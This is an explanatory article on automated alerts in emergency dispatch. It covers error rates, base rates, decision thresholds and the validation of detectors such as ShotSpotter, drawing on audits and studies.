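# AI alerts in public emergency services: reliability, over-reliance and responsibility for dispatch

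## How an automated alert becomes a dispatch

Police, fire and ambulance services have traditionally learned of emergencies through telephone calls. A call-taker in an emergency call centre asks what has happened and where, and a dispatcher decides which responders to send. In some centres one person does both jobs. Some software now monitors cameras, microphones or ground sensors and sends a message when the data resemble a fire, a gun, a gunshot or an earthquake. Other software ranks emergency calls or marks one for attention. An automated alert is a message from either kind of software that an emergency may be happening or that a call may need different handling.

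An automated alert can be wrong, and the dispatcher often has less than a minute to decide how to respond. A crew sent to a nonexistent fire cannot attend a real one, and armed officers who expect a gunman are a danger to anyone at the scene. But if the dispatcher waits for certainty and the alert is correct, people may die in the meantime.

Some alerts come from fixed rules. An engineer writes a condition, such as smoke above a certain density, and the software raises an alert whenever that condition is met. Other alerts come from machine learning. Developers feed a program many labelled examples, such as pictures with and without guns, and adjust it until its output matches the labels. Anyone with the documentation can see why a fixed rule fired. A learned model usually gives a score without a reason that a dispatcher could check, so confidence in it has to come from testing. A buyer can't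 tell from the label "AI" which kind is on offer. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a survey of the US market for the nonprofit research organisation RAND, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) count rule-based programs that imitate expert decisions as AI, alongside learned models.

### Unreported emergencies and reported ones

A system that scans for unreported emergencies, such as a wildfire camera, processes a continuous stream of data, nearly all of which shows no emergency. When it raises an alert, dispatchers have no caller to question. If it misses a fire, a passer-by can still see the smoke and phone emergency services.

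Software that sorts reports starts from a person who has already asked for help. It has more information to work with, because a call-taker can ask the caller another question, but its mistakes do a different kind of harm. If it ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint, help comes late even though the caller did everything right, and the caller may not know about the error.

### One alert, stage by stage

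In a hypothetical case, a city has cameras in its bus stations and pays a company for software that searches the footage for guns. One evening a man crosses a concourse with something long and dark in his hand.

The first stage is the sensor, here a camera that the city owns and whose position the city chose. A pillar may hide the man, the lens may be dirty, or the network may be down. The last of these is no remote possibility in a disaster: Jensen and colleagues judged that about 78 percent of the products in their survey need a continuous online connection, and only 10 percent can work fully offline. (For software that sorts calls, the "sensor" is the caller and the telephone line, with all that can go wrong in a frightened person's description.)

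The software then gives the picture a score, say 0.83. The company controls this stage because it built or licensed the model. The score measures how closely the picture resembles the guns in the training examples. It can be read as an 83 percent chance of a gun only if somebody has checked that pictures with this score show guns that often. Scores can become less reliable when the stations look unlike the places in the training pictures, or when the company changes the model. In a checklist for buyers, Jensen and colleagues warn that a vendor who replaces a product's underlying language model mid-contract can change the product's accuracy without the customer noticing. The same concern applies to image models.

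The software then raises an alert if the score is above a set threshold. In this city the threshold is 0.80, so the man with the dark object triggers an alert, though he would not have at 0.90. Whoever sets this number decides the balance between false alarms and missed emergencies for the whole city, yet it can easily end up as a technician's default. The same checklist includes the question of whether buyers can change thresholds without the vendor's help.

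In the example, one of the company's reviewers now looks at the picture and either forwards the alert or discards it. Another contract might leave this stage out. The reviewer has a still image and a few seconds, and may never have seen the station. If she discards an alert that shows a real gun, the city will not find out from its own records, because it never received the alert.

She forwards the alert to the city's security desk, where an officer opens the live camera and tries to reach the station staff. The agency makes this second check, which helps only if the officer learns something new. Two people looking at the same blurred frame can easily make the same mistake, and the second may look less carefully because he knows somebody has already looked. The desk may also be empty, or the man may have walked out of view.

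The dispatcher receives the alert, opens an incident in the computer-aided dispatch system (the software in which a centre records incidents and tracks its vehicles) and decides whom to send, how fast they should respond and what to tell them. The description can lose important details over the radio. If "possible gun, seen on camera only, nobody threatened" becomes "man with a gun", the officers will arrive prepared for a more dangerous situation. They control what they do on arrival, but they start with what the dispatcher told them and a location that may be several minutes old.

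Last, the officers write a closing report, on which all later counts of outcomes depend. If they find a man with a folded umbrella, the alert was false. If they find nobody, the report should leave the question open, but a busy officer may well tick "unfounded". A report without the alert's reference number is nearly useless for counting, because neither the city nor the company can match the outcome to the picture that triggered the alert.

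Each check before dispatch takes time, and even a careful review doesn't help the people in a station if it finishes after the shooting has ended.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that in one year ten people in the same invented city threaten others with guns in front of these cameras. The software flags nine of them. The company's reviewer mistakes one of the nine for a man with an umbrella and discards the alert, so eight alerts reach the city in time to be useful. The other two cases are missed detections, meaning real emergencies for which the system gave no alert or gave it too late. Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that a system detects. It is nine in ten for the software alone and eight in ten for the software and reviewer together.

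Over the same year the software raises 400 alerts, and the reviewers forward 40 of them to the city. Eight of the 40 are real and 32 are false alarms. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real emergencies, here eight in 40, or one in five. Without the reviewers it would have been nine in 400, or roughly one in 44. The company could advertise that its software catches nine gunmen in ten while the city's dispatchers complain that four in five of the alerts they receive are wrong, and both would be telling the truth. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which of these two quantities it describes and whether it was calculated before or after the reviewers screened the alerts.

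The measured precision also depends on who does the counting. Suppose that six of the 32 false alarms showed real pistols on plain-clothes police officers. The company may want to count these as successes because the software correctly recognised a gun, which would raise its precision from 20 to 35 percent. For the dispatcher they were false alarms, because there was no emergency. The two gunmen the software missed are not in the list of alerts that the city received. The city learns of them from witnesses and victims, if it compares their reports with the alerts.

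Validation means testing the whole system, before and during use, to learn how often it is right in local conditions; the yearly count above is a crude form of it. Verification means checking a particular alert before acting on it, as the officer at the security desk did. Usage varies, and Jensen and colleagues are describing verification when they ask emergency offices whether they can "monitor and validate outputs before acting on them". An agency needs both, because a well-tested system still produces false alarms, and checking each alert cannot reveal emergencies the system missed.

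### How much the software does by itself

At the lowest of three degrees of automation, the software only advises. It shows an alert about the man in the bus station on a screen, and a person decides whether to send a car. At the next degree, the software acts unless somebody stops it. For example, it might assign the nearest patrol car and send it after thirty seconds unless a dispatcher cancels. At the highest degree, it acts alone and people find out afterwards. For example, it might lock the station doors as soon as the score passes the threshold.

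The first and middle degrees both let a dispatcher say no, but they have opposite results when she is busy with another call. An advisory system sends nobody, while a system that acts unless stopped sends the car because her silence counts as approval. Her real power to stop it depends on what she can see and do in thirty seconds, and a cancel button without the picture beside it gives her little basis for deciding.

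One product can also combine different degrees of automation. The bus-station software might sound an alarm in the building on its own but only advise on sending police. It is therefore not enough to say that there is a human in the loop, because the degree of automation has to be settled separately for each action.

Jensen and colleagues examined products for warning the public, deciding on protective measures and running evacuations. They found AI mainly in the early steps, such as detecting a trigger or forecasting how a hazard will spread. Delivering the alert, issuing the order and moving people still relied mostly on fixed rules or human work. This is only partly reassuring, because a fixed rule, like a learned model, can send a message with nobody watching. The finding also concerns public warnings and evacuation, so it is weak evidence about the dispatch of police or ambulances.

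### The American market

Counting these products is much easier than finding out how well they work. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Jensen and colleagues searched for AI products that could support emergency management in the United States. They began with 1,892 candidates and kept 1,179, from 717 companies. Most of these do not send alerts to dispatchers. Emergency management includes disaster planning, damage surveys, shelters and rebuilding grants, and more than 40 percent of the products are general-purpose tools not designed specifically for the field.

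The survey has no separate total for automated alerts. The closest category is what it calls situational awareness, hazard monitoring and information sharing, which has 516 products, more than any of the other 44 areas of work. That category includes cameras and sensors, but also weather forecasts, satellite images and programs that scan social media. Among products for a single hazard, wildfire has the most. The survey also lists dispatch software and gun-detection sensors linked to building alarms.

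Many of the products have left the pilot stage, at least on paper:

| Public evidence of deployment | Share of products |
| --- | --- |
| Wide use, across 50 or more countries | 27% |
| Several sites, from three to thousands | 47% |
| On sale and in use, no public evidence of broad deployment | 20% |
| Pilot | 5% |

The top row consists largely of cloud platforms and office tools, which can have customers worldwide without serving any fire departments. Jensen and colleagues caution that deployment is not evidence that a product works well. They worked almost entirely from public material, much of it from the companies, and used language models to collect and classify it. Seven analysts then reviewed a random sample of 240 products and agreed with 93 percent of the classifications. Their review shows that the sorting was reasonable, but it does not establish whether the companies' statements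 were true.

AI use looks much less common inside government emergency management offices. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in which only 11 percent of local offices and 11 percent of state offices had their own AI resource. Offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access to AI as those serving fewer than 50,000. These data are more than a year old, and the numbers may have risen. They also cover offices that coordinate disaster planning and response, so they don't show how many emergency call centres or police departments use automated alerts.

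The survey by Jensen and colleagues contains no performance measurements. They did not test or rank products, or observe how any of them performed in a particular jurisdiction. Fewer than 1 percent of the products came with a company's claim to follow either of two prominent standards for governing AI, and such a claim would concern how the company manages its AI, not how many guns its software misses. Jensen and colleagues list the effects of using these products in practice among the questions they want researchers to answer within three years.

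In the meantime, they leave it to the buyer to evaluate the software. Their checklist says agencies should ask for the false positive and false negative rates, how the vendor measured them, who designed the tests, and what staff should do when the system fails or gives a bad output. Agencies should also ask themselves who has the authority to decide when a recommendation comes from software. Help may be scarce when something breaks at night, since 68 percent of the companies do not publicly advertise round-the-clock technical assistance.

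## Why most alerts of rare emergencies are false, and when to act on one

A dispatcher needs to know the base rate, as well as a system's false positive and false negative rates, to tell how likely an alert is to be real. The base rate is how often the emergency occurs among everything the system examines. Fires and gunmen appear in so few camera images that even a tiny false positive rate can produce more false alerts than real ones.

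### From base rate to precision

Suppose software examines N images. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of images without an emergency that set off an alert anyway. (Some papers call f the "false alarm rate", a phrase that other people use for the share of alerts that are false. The two can differ enormously.) An emergency appears in bN images, and the software flags sbN of them. It also flags f(1 − b)N of the images that show no emergency. Dividing the real alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

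precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Here is an example with invented numbers. A city has 1,000 cameras watching for fires, and each takes one image a minute, or 1.44 million images a day across the city. The software wrongly flags one image in 100,000, which makes 14.4 false alarms a day. Three fires a day break out in view of the cameras (a real city would have to estimate this figure, since some fires go unrecorded), and the software detects 90 percent of them, or 2.7 a day. Precision is 2.7 divided by 17.1, or about 16 percent, so about five alerts in six are false. The formula gives the same answer if each fire counts as one image, so that b is three in 1.44 million.

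An overall accuracy figure hides these problems, because software that never raised an alert would miss every fire and still be right about 99.9998 percent of the city's images. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point with a model that is 99 percent accurate but detects none of the rare events.

Results from real emergency calls match the formula closely. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied a machine-learning model that analyzed call audio in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. It processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned an arrest that ambulance crews had not witnessed. Its sensitivity was 85.0 percent and its false-positive rate 2.6 percent. Those figures imply about 944 real alerts and 4,366 false ones,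 which matches the reported precision of 17.8 percent. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, found a precision of 20.9 percent, with similar error rates, in an earlier test on 108,607 calls from 2014.

The Copenhagen model's false-positive rate was about 2,600 times that of the hypothetical fire cameras, yet its precision was slightly higher because the base rate was much higher. About one call in 150 concerned a cardiac arrest, while only one image in 480,000 showed a new fire.

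The dispatchers in the 2021 study recognised 77.5 percent of cardiac arrests, fewer than the model, but their precision was 55.8 percent because they wrongly suspected an arrest in only 0.4 percent of the other calls. When emergencies are rare, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on sensitivity. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed this for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. It assumed a million log records a day and two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, a detector that caught every trace would have a precision of 66 percent, and one that caught only 70 percent of them would have a precision of 58 percent. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the precision would be about 2 percent even if the detector caught every trace.

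### Adding a human reviewer

Suppose a reviewer checks each fire alert before it reaches the dispatcher, and passes on 95 percent of the real alerts and 5 percent of the false ones (again, invented numbers). The dispatcher then receives 2.565 real alerts and 0.72 false ones a day, so precision rises from 16 to about 78 percent. The review multiplies the ratio of real to false alerts, initially 2.7 to 14.4, by 95/5, or 19.

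Sensitivity falls from 90 to 85.5 percent, because she discards one real alert in 20. That amounts to roughly one fire a week.

The factor of 19 assumes that she judges these alerts as accurately as any others. But the software has already removed the easy cases, leaving fog that looks like smoke to her too. If she passed 20 percent of the false alerts instead of 5 percent, precision would be 47 percent. An agency should therefore measure a reviewer's error rates on the alerts that the software produces.

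### Ignoring, checking or sending

A precision of 16 percent sounds poor, but it doesn't settle what the dispatcher should do. She can ignore the alert, send a crew at once or check first, and each choice has an expected loss. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, L the loss if a real emergency gets no response, C the cost of a needless dispatch, D the loss from delay when a check holds up a real response, and R the cost of the review itself. Set C at 1, so that one needless trip by a fire engine is the unit, and let L be 20, R 0.05 and p 0.16:

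| Choice | Expected loss | If D = 2 | If D = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore | pL | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Send at once | (1 − p)C | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Check first | pD + R | 0.37 | 1.33 |

Checking is the best choice when delay does modest harm, but not when the fire spreads fast or the check is slow. The break-even point is a D of about 4.9. Ignoring the alert is the worst choice in both columns, even though the alert is probably false.

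The table assumes that the check is always right. With the reviewer's error rates from above, the expected loss from checking at D = 2 rises from 0.37 to 0.56, mostly because she sometimes discards a real fire. Checking is still better than sending at once, but by a smaller margin. A second check after hers would be worse than sending at once. By then p is 0.78, so sending at once has an expected loss of only 0.22, while another check with the same delay would have an expected loss of at least 1.61.

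Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, send the patient home or order an imperfect test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives equations for two cut-off probabilities of disease. Below the lower one, even a positive test would not justify treatment, and above the upper one, even a negative test would not justify withholding it. In the fire example, with the fallible reviewer and D = 2, checking is the best choice when p is between about 0.6 and 23 percent.

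### The break-even point, and why armed police need better odds

Sometimes no check is possible, and the dispatcher must either send or ignore. The two choices are equally good when pL = (1 − p)C. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p = C / (C + L)

Medicine has had this formula for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the same expression.

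For the fire engine, with C at 1 and L at 20, the break-even is 1/21, or 4.8 percent, so the city should accept up to 20 needless trips for each real fire. Using Copenhagen data, Blomberg and colleagues calculated that dispatchers who acted on every alert would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response, a 2.7 percent increase in such dispatches. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. Acting on every alert is worthwhile if a missed arrest is at least 28 times as bad as a needless ambulance trip, which seems easy to argue in a city with ambulances to spare. The case is weaker where the extra trip takes the last free crew, and recognising an arrest does not guarantee that the patient survives.

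C is much higher for armed police, because a needless dispatch can end with officers shooting someone. In 2014 a dispatcher sent police to a report of a person pointing a gun at people. An officer fatally shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old who had been playing with an airsoft pistol, within seconds of arriving.

Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (2018), begin with that case and then test in a laboratory how advance information affects such decisions. In their first experiment, 51 officers and 102 students saw photographs of men holding either a gun or a harmless object, and had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". On half the trials, a message had told them that the man was armed, and it was right three times in four. They chose to shoot an unarmed man 20.2 percent of the time when the message was wrong, compared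 with 14.7 percent when there was no weapon message. A statistical model of their choices suggested that the false message made evidence for holding fire build up more slowly, in officers and students alike. Pressing a button in response to a photograph is very different from facing someone on a street at night, and the experiment gives no value for C, but it supports the view that a false gun alert can itself make a shooting more likely.

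If a needless armed response is as bad as leaving a real gunman unanswered, C equals L and the break-even is 50 percent. An alert with p = 0.16 would then justify a fire engine but not armed officers. L is also higher for a gunman than for a typical fire, but if C is 20 and L is 100, the break-even is still 17 percent, more than three times the engine's 4.8 percent. The two would match only if the harm from an unanswered gunman were 20 times the harm from a needless armed dispatch. Dispatchers can also lower C, for instance by telling officers that nobody has confirmed the gun.

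Somebody has to choose these costs, because the software does not supply them, and people's instincts can differ widely from the formula. In the studies of tuberculosis that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, calculated break-even points were around 2 to 3 percent, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent. One explanation is that doctors count a death they cause by needless treatment as worse than a death they fail to prevent. A police chief could reasonably take the same view, but should then say so and set C accordingly.

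The formula also assumes that L stays the same whatever p is, which is probably untrue for camera alerts. Thick smoke gets a high score, but passers-by will soon phone about it, so the alert saves little time. A faint plume on an empty hillside gets a low score, but sending an engine early may do the most good there.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but makes the software miss more fires, and lowering it does the opposite. The middle row below is the invented city as before, and the other two rows are equally invented:

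| Threshold | Fires detected per day (of 3) | False alarms per day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 2.1 | 1.44 | 59% |
| Middle | 2.7 | 14.4 | 16% |
| Low | 2.85 | 144 | 2% |

Average precision is a poor guide for setting the threshold, because the alerts just above the threshold are the least likely to be real. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 0.6 real alerts and about 13 false ones a day, so only 4.4 percent of the added alerts are real. That is slightly below the break-even point for sending an engine at once, but well within the range where a check is worthwhile. Lowering it again, from middle to low, adds 0.15 real alerts and about 130 false ones a day. Only 0.1 percent of these are real, which is too few to justify even checking them.

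Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, measured the trade-off between missed fires and false alarms in two publicly available machine-learning detectors, using 4,306 test images. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3 percent of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 cut the misses to 4.3 and 2.3 percent but raised false alarms on the other images from under 1 percent to 2.4 and 2.9 percent. The same threshold can therefore produce different error rates in different products.

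He therefore chose each threshold to meet a target miss rate. The method sorts images that contain fire or smoke by score and puts the threshold where only the permitted share falls below it. For a 5 percent target, the usual threshold was 0.28 for one detector and 0.42 for the other. False alarms ran from 1.2 to 3.0 percent of the images without fire or smoke, depending on the detector and on how he combined its findings into one score. Tightening the target to 1 percent raised them to between 6.7 and 21.9 percent. No threshold could catch some fires, such as a tiny blaze on the horizon to which the detector gave no score. An overall target can also hide a higher miss rate for some kinds of image. At the 5 percent setting, the detectors still missed more than 8 percent of the images that showed smoke without flames.

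At 1.44 million images a day, a false-positive rate of 1.2 percent would produce about 17,000 false alarms daily. Ordinary footage should produce fewer, because the test set includes many scenes that resemble fire, such as fog and clouds. Even so, 1.2 percent is 1,200 times the rate of one in 100,000 assumed for the invented city, and no threshold in the study brings the rate close to that level.

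### Images that repeat

Software can avoid some false alarms by comparing images over time. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a fire detector that raises an alarm only after signs of fire persist across several video frames. On 25 clips without a fire, this confirmation step cut the number with false alarms from 13 (52 percent) to one (4 percent). The system still detected 23 of 24 real events. Filters that judged each still image separately reduced false alarms from 19.4 to 8.9 percent, but sensitivity fell from 89.7 to 53.6 percent. The difference between the two methods is large, though 25 clips are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate that a city could rely on.

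Extra information can improve detection without raising false alarms, which moving a threshold cannot do. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models on single camera images, then added a reference image. The models recognised between 51 and 64 percent of smoke images without the reference image and between 55 and 74 percent with it. Four models also raised more false alarms when given the reference image, but the other two raised none in either condition.

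The calculation for the invented city also wrongly assumed that its 1.44 million images were independent. A camera facing a foggy hillside takes nearly the same picture every minute, so if one picture sets off an alert, the next probably will too. An average of 14.4 false alarms a day could mean a hundred on one foggy morning and none for the rest of the week. On that morning, p would be far below 16 percent, and the reviewer would not have time to check each alert properly. Researchers can allow for this by counting events instead of individual images or records. Axelsson grouped his million log records into 100,000 events of ten records each, and *AI4Fire* calculates its margins of error from 17 separate fires rather than from its 224 test images.

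Waiting for more evidence delays the response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes deliberate waiting periods as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. For fires, D should include the wait. With one image a minute, a rule that requires three suspicious images in a row delays every real alert by two minutes.

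## Testing a detection system before relying on it

A vendor chooses when and where to demonstrate its system, so a successful demonstration shows only that the system can work. To validate the system, the agency first decides what event it wants to detect and which record will count as the truth. It then tests the system on local data before running it silently, on live data with the alerts hidden from dispatchers. If the errors are tolerable, the agency puts the system into use in stages, with written conditions for stopping. It tests again whenever the software or sensors change.

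More than 170 police departments use ShotSpotter, an acoustic gunshot detection system made up of microphones and software from the American company SoundThinking. Auditors in Chicago and New York examined it only after years of use, and the company still disputes such audits' findings on its accuracy.

### From a bang to an alert

ShotSpotter's sensors pick up loud, sudden sounds. A bang reaches the nearest sensor first, and one 340 metres farther away about a second later. Software uses fixed geometric rules to calculate where the sound came from, based on these time differences and the angles at which it arrives. Another program filters out sounds that are clearly not gunfire. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) calls this filter an algorithm, which leaves open whether it uses machine learning.

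A SoundThinking employee then listens to the recording, looks at the waveform and publishes or dismisses the alert. The software can misclassify fireworks as gunfire, and the reviewer is supposed to catch these errors. The company aims to finish the review within 60 seconds of the shot. In Chicago, a police analyst passed the published alert to the city's emergency communications office, which sent officers.

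### The 97 percent figure

SoundThinking claims that ShotSpotter is 97 percent accurate and has a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, puts accuracy at 97.63 percent for 2022, a year with 270,367 alerts. The calculation relies on police departments to report possible errors and counts an alert as correct if nobody reports a problem with it. SoundThinking investigates each report and decides whether the system raised a false alarm, missed a shooting or placed it more than 25 metres from the true location, or whether the report was mistaken.

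Suppose a city receives 1,000 alerts, and fireworks set off 300 of them. If officers report every false alarm, the system's measured accuracy is 70 percent. If they report only five, it is 99.5 percent, and if they report none, it is 100 percent. An officer who finds an empty street usually has nothing to report, because she can't tell whether somebody fired a gun there and left.

Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) tested whether departments that rarely report errors distort the measured accuracy. Excluding the tenth of departments that reported errors least often lowered the 2020 accuracy figure from 97.66 to 96.96 percent. This check relies on the remaining departments' reports being complete, so it cannot reveal errors that nearly all departments leave unreported.

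Police records in New York suggest that such errors exist. In June 2023, officers there marked 47 of 940 alerts, or 5 percent, as unfounded, a category that includes firecrackers. Although one city in one month is a small sample, that rate is about 14 times Edgeworth's figure of 0.36 percent for false alarms across all customers in 2022.

Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) object that customers' error reports cannot replace rigorous testing, and that SoundThinking had published no false-positive and false-negative rates measured under realistic conditions. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) rejects the charge that the company never published validation results. But on a web page about whether anybody has tested the system for false alerts, SoundThinking cites Edgeworth's figure of 0.5 percent and does not name a test.

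### Which record counts as the truth

Auditors in both cities instead used records of what police found when they went to look. The second audit is the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024.

| | Chicago | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | January 2020 to May 2021 | Eight sampled months, 2022 and 2023 |
| Alerts | 50,176 | 940 in June 2023 |
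| What counted as confirmation | A police report of a probable gun crime | A gun, casings, video, a witness, a victim, an arrest or a 911 call |
| Share confirmed | 9.1% of all alerts, 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome | 8–20% by month, 13% in June 2023 |

Chicago's records were poor. One alert in six had no recorded outcome, and officers closed 29,480 alerts under the code "other police service", which does not show whether there was gunfire. The 4,556 alerts that led to a report of gun crime may not all have been gunfire either, because they include cases of illegal possession, where officers may have found a gun on somebody who had not fired it.

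SoundThinking (2024) replied in a letter to the comptroller that a lack of evidence of a shooting does not show that none took place. Revolvers don't eject their casings, and casings from other guns can stay inside a car or be picked up by the gunman. Many shots hit nobody, wounded people may leave, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company enclosed recordings from alerts that police had not confirmed, and said anyone could recognise them as gunfire. Since it chose the recordings itself, they can show that some unconfirmed alerts were real, but not how many.

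The objection is sound, and it makes the audits less conclusive than they first appear. Of New York's 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122, rejected 47 and could not resolve 771. Precision was therefore between 13 percent, if all the unresolved alerts were false, and 95 percent, if they were all real. The true figure depends on how often officers find evidence of a real shooting. If they find it at half of real shootings, precision was about 26 percent. Precision could have been 95 percent only if they find it at about one real shooting in seven.

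Neither the auditors nor the company estimated that share. A city could estimate it before buying a system by taking past gunfire that street cameras recorded and counting how often patrols found casings or a victim. It could also ask independent listeners to judge the unresolved recordings, mixed with known fireworks, without telling them which are which. The New York police told the auditors that they were open to a better standard but that nobody had recommended one. The police did not track whether later investigation confirmed an alert, so they could not test their claim that the true number was higher.

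Emergency calls are a poor record to test a gunshot detection system against, because many shootings may go unreported. SoundThinking's letter cites a police estimate that 75 to 80 percent of shots fired in New York are not reported to 911. Edgeworth repeats a Brookings Institution figure of 88 percent for Washington, but that research used ShotSpotter data to count the gunfire. Any false alerts in the data would be counted as unreported shootings and inflate the percentage.

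### Local tests, and the gunfire missed in Manhattan

A demonstration on an open site is a poor guide to how a gunshot detection system will perform on a street of tall buildings. In a local test, the agency chooses the street corners and times, has marksmen fire into a bullet trap, and adds fireworks, nail guns and backfiring cars to check for false alerts. Because the agency knows when and where the marksmen fired, it can compare the alerts with a list of real shots that doesn't depend on the system.

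New York learned only after installing ShotSpotter that its buildings could interfere with gunshot detection. The police contract required the system to detect and locate 90 percent of outdoor gunfire in the covered areas, excluding guns with silencers and the smallest calibres. In 2022 ShotSpotter met the target in four boroughs but missed it in Manhattan in eight of the twelve months. From August 2019 to December 2022, it missed the Manhattan target in 30 of 41 months. The company blamed noise, building density and the type of construction in Harlem.

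The formula behind these rates is generous:

rate = published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + dismissed shootings)

Missed shootings are those the sensors did not detect, and dismissed shootings are those the software or the reviewer mistook for something else. In February 2022 Manhattan had 105 published alerts, 25 missed shootings and 5 dismissed ones, so published alerts made up 78 percent of the total. This rate counts every published alert as a real shooting, so false alarms raise it. Another 165 alerts for firecrackers that month would have raised it to 90 percent. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the comptroller's office said that the contract gave the company a significant incentive to over-report, though the audit does not accuse the company of padding its numbers.

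In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 known shootings that produced none, so the formula gives a detection rate of 88 percent. If only 8 to 20 percent of the alerts were real, the range the auditors confirmed citywide, the system caught between 36 and 59 percent of the known shootings. This estimate is rough because it applies citywide percentages, mostly from other months, to one borough, but it counts detected and missed shootings in the same way, including only those that police could confirm. Neither calculation includes gunfire that sensors, callers and patrols all missed.

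### Silent running, and how little a month contains

During silent running, the system monitors real streets at all hours and records its alerts in a log that dispatchers cannot see. The agency learns how many alerts to expect, when they come in bursts and how often the connection fails. A short trial can still give a misleading estimate of the workload. Chicago had 1,270 alerts in February 2020 and 4,000 in May 2021. The log should include the sounds that reviewers dismissed, and the contract has to guarantee the agency access to the log.

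Nobody rushes to the scene of a silent alert, which makes the truth harder to establish. The agency can compare the log with emergency calls and hospital admissions, and send somebody the next morning to search a random sample of locations. It may discover that the system heard a shooting nobody phoned in, and that a victim waited for help. That is a strong reason to keep the trial no longer than necessary. (Software that talks to callers cannot easily run silently, so a review of every call it handles, as in New Orleans, has to do the same job.)

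How long a trial needs to run depends on the number of real emergencies, which is usually small. The invented city with cameras in its bus stations had ten gunmen a year. A one-month trial there would include fewer than one on average, with a 43 percent chance of none.

Gunfire is more common, but the uncertainty is still wide. Suppose that a trial area has ten shootings known from other sources and the system detects nine. The measured sensitivity is 90 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true sensitivities that fit this result, runs from 55 to over 99 percent:

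| Known shootings in the trial | Detected | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 55% to over 99% |
| 30 | 27 | 73% to 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |

At ten shootings a month, the test in the last row takes ten months. A vendor's demonstration in which the system detects all five shots is even weaker evidence, because a system that misses 45 percent of shots would pass it one time in 20. To rule out a miss rate above 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, the buyer needs 29 shots in a row without a miss. These calculations assume that the shots are independent, so firing all 29 from the same corner would mostly test how well the system works at that corner.

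False alarms are so common that an agency can measure their rate much sooner than it can learn how many shootings the system misses. After a month of testing, the agency can know whether it could handle the workload they create.

### Going live in stages

Running a system silently cannot show how people will behave once they receive its alerts. An agency can limit the risk by starting in a few districts, or by sending officers only to the stronger alerts. Denver7's *Denver leaders are deciding the future of gunshot detection technology* reports that the city's police respond when the system detects three or more shots, when a 911 call matches the alert or when the alert comes from a known hotspot. In an independent evaluation in Fayetteville, North Carolina, Duke's Wilson Center found that alerts without a 911 call yielded less evidence and fewer victims. It suggested a similar rule, giving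 single-shot alerts lower priority when no call confirms them. The available data did not show whether officers had confirmed the gunfire at the scene, so the evaluation could not compare the accuracy of alerts and calls.

An agency can also measure what the system achieves by starting in some districts before others, especially if it picks the first districts by lot. Without such a comparison, response times are hard to interpret. New York's auditors found that in June 2023 officers arrived on average 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds. Publicly available data showed a difference of five minutes, but they compared alerts with a broader class of calls that included robberies and burglaries. The police argued that the real gain was larger, because callers may wait minutes before phoning. They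 may be right, but the response times also leave out the average of 43 seconds between the shot and the alert reaching police.

Reaching alerts faster does not make the police faster overall. Officers cannot answer other calls while they are investigating an alert. In New York, they spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert, and unconfirmed and unfounded alerts together took up about 427 hours that June even if only one officer went to each. CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology* cites an analysis by University of Chicago researchers in which response times improved by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that lost ShotSpotter. Changes in staffing or crime could have contributed, so this does not prove that the alerts had slowed police down. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) reports no meaningful effect on response times in Detroit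 and mixed results in St. Louis.

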